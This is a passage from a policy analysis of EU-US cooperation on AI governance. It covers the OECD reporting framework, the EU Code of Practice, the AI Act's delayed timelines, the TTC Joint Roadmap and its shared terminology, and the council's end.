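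The new questions also cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, which barely figured in the debate of 2023. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. Public reports can be useful because they reveal such gaps across a whole group of companies. However, the companies write the answers themselves, which is still far from the external audit that Vestager had in mind, and the 31 organisations are a small, self-selected group.

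The G7's political interest in the subject faded sooner than the OECD's work on it. Shamir and Khullar found in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025) that the leaders hardly discussed the governance of leading AI models at their June 2025 summit in Canada.

### The EU Code of Practice and American objections

In July 2025 the EU got its own voluntary code, the EU Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The EU code is more specific than the Hiroshima code. On copyright, for example, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect data, and to keep their web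 crawlers away from sites known for piracy.

The two codes are connected, because the AI Act required the EU code's drafters to take international approaches into account. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* overstates the connection by describing the act itself as inspired by the Hiroshima code. Most of the act cannot have been, because the Commission proposed it two and a half years before the Hiroshima code existed.

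The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the OECD's new questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice in June 2026. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions cover topics that are also in the AI Act or the Code of Practice. Of those questions, 58%, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. A company that has done the work to meet those requirements can therefore reuse much of it in its public report to the OECD.

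Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 the Trump administration had made clear that it considered the AI Act hostile to innovation and to America. American AI companies were lobbying harder against parts of the act, and some of the European lawmakers who had negotiated it feared that the Commission would weaken the EU's code to please the US government. In April, while the experts were still working on the code, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft.

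The change of president is part of the explanation, but the two codes also differed in their legal backing, which had mattered in 2023. The Biden administration could support voluntary codes in Luleå because no American law stood behind them. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary only in that a company may prove its compliance in another way. The duties themselves are binding and fall largely on American companies.

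The code also met opposition in Europe. Civil society groups thought its drafters had conceded too much to the companies, while the heads of leading European firms called in early July 2025 for a two-year "clock-stop" on the act and the code. The executives cited the act's complexity and its harm to European competitiveness, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

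### Vestager's forecast against the calendar

Vestager had forecast that the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years, which, counted from 31 May 2023, meant between the end of November 2025 and the end of May 2026. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main parts apply from different dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the EU has since done so.

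| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date | Time after Luleå |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 1 year 8 months |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 2 years 2 months |
| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 4 years 6 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 5 years 2 months |

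Vestager's timeline was slightly too pessimistic for generative AI, the subject of the joint code, since the duties for model providers began about four months before the earliest date she had given. However, the Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August 2026, so she was about two months too optimistic about enforcement. The Hiroshima code had been available for 21 months when the duties began, which is roughly the role she had wanted a voluntary code to play.

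Her estimate, which she had called a best case, was much too optimistic for high-risk uses. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants does not have to meet the act's high-risk duties until four and a half years after Luleå. The Hiroshima code does little to help in the meantime, because the G7 wrote it for developers of the most advanced systems, and many sellers of hiring software do not develop such systems.

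## The joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management

The EU and the US said in May 2022 that they would write a Joint Roadmap on AI, and they published it at the December 2022 ministerial. It covered AI of every kind, including software that ranks job applicants, while the later Hiroshima code is for developers of the most advanced AI. The two sides had agreed in writing to the roadmap, but not to Vestager's code.

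### What the two sides planned

The Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) set out three strands of work for the EU and the US. They would agree on shared terms, such as "risk", "harm", "bias" and "safety". They would cooperate in the international bodies that write technical standards, and collect tools for making AI trustworthy. They would monitor and measure existing and new AI risks.

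Three of the planned products would have been directly useful to companies and researchers. A public online repository would hold metrics and methods for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is. Officials would maintain a tracker of known and emerging risks, using data on incidents in which AI had caused harm. The two sides also planned joint tests and evaluations. Jeanmaire cited the repository as an example of the tangible results the Roadmap could bring, and Omaar welcomed the plan as practical in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*.

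The short-term objectives were mostly preparation. Officials would set up three expert groups, compare the terms in key EU and US documents, survey existing standards, and settle how to choose tools and track risks. In the long term they would revise the terms, fill the repository, create benchmarks and forecast future risks. The Roadmap sets no deadlines for these objectives.

The EU and the US also wrote that they "may have different views on regulatory approaches". They named three possible differences: who must assess the risks, whether anyone is legally responsible for running a risk management system, and how to balance binding rules with voluntary measures. These were the main differences between the draft AI Act and the voluntary NIST framework. The Roadmap dealt instead with how to describe and measure risk, where agreement was more likely.

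### How shared terms and tests could help companies

The TTC's experts later presented a list of terms in Luleå, the first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, they argued that aligned terms would increase legal certainty, help people spot new risks sooner and reduce the cost of compliance.

A company would need to show that its software for ranking job applicants does not discriminate before selling it in the EU, and American employers, who could be liable for a discriminatory result, might ask for the same evidence. If the EU and the US defined and measured bias differently, the company might have to test its software twice and write two sets of documents. With a shared definition and metric, it could run one test and use the result in both places. Each side could still decide how much bias was too much and who was liable for a failure.

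International standards could also save work. The Roadmap's appendix explains that European standards bodies can adopt a suitable international standard and propose it as one that supports the AI Act. If EU and US experts helped write a good international standard on bias, European companies could use it to help meet the act's requirements, and American companies could follow it voluntarily.

Common tests are hard to design because the same system can be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another. The two sides acknowledged in the Roadmap that accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a system is fit to use. Hiring software, for example, may rank most applicants well and still be unfair to a small group. A joint test would therefore have to cover how a model is used as well as the model itself, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. The Roadmap was meant to solve the measurement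 problem that Amodei raised in Luleå.

### What the experts had ready for Luleå

By the time of the Luleå meeting, the EU and the US had launched the three expert groups, one for each strand. In the joint statement, the White House reported two results, the list of 65 terms and a map of each side's involvement in standards work. The map was only part of what the Roadmap required, since officials still had to identify the standards they wanted to cooperate on.

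The third group, on monitoring and measuring risks, had nothing to present. The two sides promised "a catalogue of existing and emergent risks", which would also cover the challenges of generative AI. This sounds like less than the Roadmap's tracker, which was supposed to grow as new incidents occurred, because a catalogue can be a fixed list. The statement does not mention the repository or the joint tests.

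The ministers had more to show for their work on electric lorries. In Luleå they displayed a high-power charging connector based on a standard that American and European experts had helped develop. Engineers can check fairly easily whether a plug fits, but experts defining "bias" have to consider that the term also matters in discrimination law.

The "special emphasis" on generative AI came at an awkward time for the terminology group, whose experts had decided not to define terms that lawmakers were still discussing. They put 41 such terms on a "pending" list, including "generative artificial intelligence", "foundation models" and "artificial intelligence" itself. They did define "large language model" and "chatbot".

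They also left "risk" and "harm" pending, although they had chosen terms based on their importance to a risk-based approach. The two sides' definitions of risk were fairly similar. According to the Roadmap's appendix, NIST combined the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, and the draft AI Act classified systems partly by the probability and severity of harm. The main difference was that NIST also counted good consequences, so a risk could include opportunities.

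### How the experts defined bias

For each of the 65 terms, the experts looked for existing EU and US definitions, then chose, combined or rewrote them. Their entry on "AI (or algorithmic) bias" is an example of this.

The EU definition came from a self-assessment checklist that the Commission's expert group on AI published in 2020. It describes bias as consistent errors by a computer system that lead to unfair results, such as favouring "one arbitrary group of users". The US definition came from the glossary of AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit developed by IBM. It calls bias a systematic error and identifies the concern for fairness as unwanted bias that advantages privileged groups and disadvantages unprivileged ones.

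The experts kept the European sentence about repeatable errors and unfair outcomes, but replaced its example of an "arbitrary group" with the American one about privileged and unprivileged groups. They also adapted the European list of causes, which includes existing social prejudice, technical limits and use in unexpected settings. The resulting definition is broader than either source, and both sides could accept it without giving anything up. A seller of hiring software would still have needed the repository to find out which metric to use and how large a difference between groups counts as bias.

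Other entries involved less compromise. The experts took the definition of "profiling" from the EU's data protection law and entered it in both the European and the American column. For "trustworthy AI", they put the EU's three requirements, that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, before NIST's list of characteristics. "Test", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" have no EU definition, and the experts took all four definitions from an American commission on AI and national security.

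More than 20 of the 65 entries have a definition from only one side, so the joint statement's description of the list as terms with "their U.S. and EU interpretations" overstates its coverage. Some definitions came from laws or official documents, while others came from textbooks, company glossaries or the experts' own knowledge, so a "US definition" in the list was not necessarily the US government's position.

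### The objection from consumer groups

BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, had objected to the whole exercise before the list existed. In February 2023 it published its criticism with the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a network of 77 consumer and digital rights groups. BEUC's director general, Monique Goyens, said in *EU-US roadmap on AI risks interfering with EU’s artificial intelligence regulation* (2023) that the Roadmap "goes too far in trying to define key artificial intelligence concepts". She wanted elected legislators to define them.

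BEUC and TACD's *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) makes the argument at greater length. EU product safety law already defined words such as "safety" and "risk", and only the EU's Court of Justice could interpret them. Other concepts, including bias, were being negotiated as part of the AI Act. If EU and US officials agreed on a definition first, lawmakers might feel pressure to adopt it, or standards bodies might copy it when they filled in the details of the act. The groups warned that a narrow TTC definition of bias might not cover every type of discrimination that the EU addresses.

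Officials addressed this at a public event on the Roadmap that month, where the Commission and NIST presented the work under the heading "Retaining full autonomy, TTC will not produce standards", according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023). The Roadmap states that the choice of metrics for the repository would not limit what either side could regulate. In the first edition of the terminology, the experts added that they were not aiming for complete harmonisation and had left out terms under legislative discussion to avoid interfering.

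The list of pending terms addressed much of BEUC and TACD's objection, since it kept the TTC from defining "risk" and "harm" while the EU was negotiating its law. But the experts still defined "bias", which BEUC and TACD had used as their example. The promise not to write standards also only partly addressed the objection, because the two sides intended to lead in the bodies that do write them. BEUC and TACD pointed out that industry has far more representatives in those bodies than consumers do.

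The groups found the Roadmap's risk tracker interesting and thought it could help regulators decide which uses to classify as high-risk. They wanted the repository to favour peer-reviewed metrics, because an existing OECD collection contained many that AI companies had developed. Their main complaint about the joint tests was that the Roadmap did not specify who would carry them out. They wanted independent assessors to do so, at least for riskier systems, since a company has a conflict of interest when it judges a product it is eager to sell. In Luleå, Reeve Givens raised a similar worry about audits.

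### The second edition

The Commission and NIST asked outside experts for comments on the 65 terms between 27 October and 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The terminology group then added 13 terms, amended 24, and published the second edition of the Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* for the sixth ministerial in April 2024.

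Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the group took this as evidence of "an emerging consensus". That is a weak inference from 34 contributions, because people may have had no interest in a term like "scalability" or no time to discuss it. The group also set aside comments about pending terms, so proposed definitions of "risk" had no effect.

Some of the new terms reflect the emphasis on generative AI that the ministers had asked for in Luleå. The experts defined "prompt", "prompt engineering" and "confabulation". They preferred "confabulation" to the more common "hallucination" for false but plausible answers from a generative system. They used the phrase "generative AI" in these definitions without defining it. They also moved "AI system", "training data", "deep fake" and the life cycle of an AI system off the pending list.

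The experts still had not included a definition of "risk", even though the final AI Act, which the European Parliament had adopted in March 2024, contained one. They did take their definition of "deep fake" from the act and base their definition of "training data" on it. BEUC and TACD had feared the reverse, that the TTC's definitions would shape the law.

The group also rewrote its entry on bias. The second edition uses "bias" neutrally for an AI system's different treatment of different groups, and "harmful bias" for cases with unfair or discriminatory results. Software that gives disabled applicants extra time in an online test would be biased in the neutral sense but not harmful. The first edition was less clear. Its entry on AI bias began with the words "Harmful AI bias", and a separate entry for "harmful bias" dealt largely with human prejudice.

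The change to the definition of "discrimination" was less fortunate. The first edition quoted an EU text that mentions sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The second edition refers to different treatment based on "factors such as their ethnicity, culture or religion". The words "such as" leave room for the other grounds, and the list is not binding, but a reader could easily take the definition to be narrower than EU law, which is close to what the consumer groups had warned about.

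Six experts prepared the second edition. Three worked for NIST and one for the Commission. The other two were Andrea Renda of CEPS, who had moderated the panel in Luleå, and Gry Hasselbalch of the EU-funded project InTouchAI.eu. None represented a consumer organisation, though anyone, including consumer groups, could submit comments.

### The tracker, the repository and the joint evaluations

None of these three products seems to have appeared. The fifth ministerial, in Washington on 30 January 2024, would have been a natural occasion to present one, eight months after Luleå. The two sides issued separate accounts of that meeting instead of a joint statement. The White House (2024) noted progress on the Roadmap but named no new AI product. In a factsheet, the European Commission (2024) gave the endorsement of the G7 code as the meeting's result on AI.

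At the sixth ministerial, in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, the EU and the US presented the second edition of the terminology. They also announced a dialogue between two new bodies, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. According to the White House, their scientists would exchange information on benchmarks, potential risks and future technology trends, which would help carry out the Roadmap. Eunews reported that the dialogue would cover developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI models.

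This was the closest the two sides came to the joint evaluations. The new bodies were better suited to the task than a terminology group, because testing advanced models was part of their work. But agreeing to exchange information about benchmarks is a much weaker commitment than planning to build them together. The joint statement from Leuven does not mention a risk tracker, a catalogue of risks or a repository.

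The order of the work helps explain this. The Roadmap called for agreed terms first, then criteria for choosing metrics, and then a repository and common tests. The experts spent about 16 months on two editions of the terms, and by then the TTC had held its last ministerial. They had also postponed defining "risk", a definition that anyone building a risk tracker would have needed early.

### The end of the TTC

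The Leuven meeting, which Blinken had called the "capstone TTC", was the last before the American election of November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two sides planned to ask companies and other groups about the forum's future. Trump took office in January 2025, and no ministerial has taken place since. In May 2025 the French think tank Institut Montaigne called the council "effectively dormant" (reported in Export Compliance Daily, *EU Can Still Seek Export Control Cooperation With US Despite ‘Dormant’ TTC*, 2025).

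The European Commission has since written on the TTC's community website that the council had served as a forum "between 2021-2024" and that "this cooperation format is no longer active". It also announced that the website, where consumer groups and companies had commented on the Roadmap, would close as of 30 September 2026.

The EU and the US still talk about trade, but through other channels. In June 2026 the EU adopted two regulations to carry out the tariff commitments in a 2025 joint statement, according to EUbusiness's *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined a meeting of EU trade ministers by video. The summary in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) covers trade relations and economic security but does not mention AI.

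Mark Scott, who had reported from Luleå, argues in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance even as they lose trust in each other. He says the turning point for European officials was Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, rather than a dispute over technology. The attempt came too late to explain why the TTC stopped meeting, but it makes a revival less likely. If Scott is right about AI governance, the shared terms and tests could still be useful, though no joint forum is now working on them.

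The table compares the Roadmap's main objectives with what the two sides announced before the TTC stopped meeting.

| Objective in the Joint Roadmap | Timescale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set up three expert groups | Short term | Launched by May 2023 |
| Consult outside experts and interest groups | Short term | Public event in February 2023; call for comments in October and November 2023 |
| Compare key EU and US terms | Short term | 65 terms in May 2023, without "risk" or "harm" |
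| Survey standards and each side's part in writing them | Short term | Each side's involvement mapped by May 2023 |
| Identify AI standards for cooperation | Short term | None named in the joint statements of 2023 and 2024 |
| Agree how to select and evaluate tools | Short term | Nothing announced |
| Agree how to track risks | Short term | Catalogue of risks promised in May 2023; none announced since |
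| Revise the shared terms | Long term | Second edition in April 2024, with 13 terms added and 24 amended |
| Fill and maintain the repository of metrics | Long term | Nothing announced |
| Create benchmarks and evaluations of AI risks | Long term | Dialogue on benchmarks agreed in April 2024; no joint evaluation announced |
| Forecast future risks | Long term | Future trends included in the same dialogue; no forecast announced |
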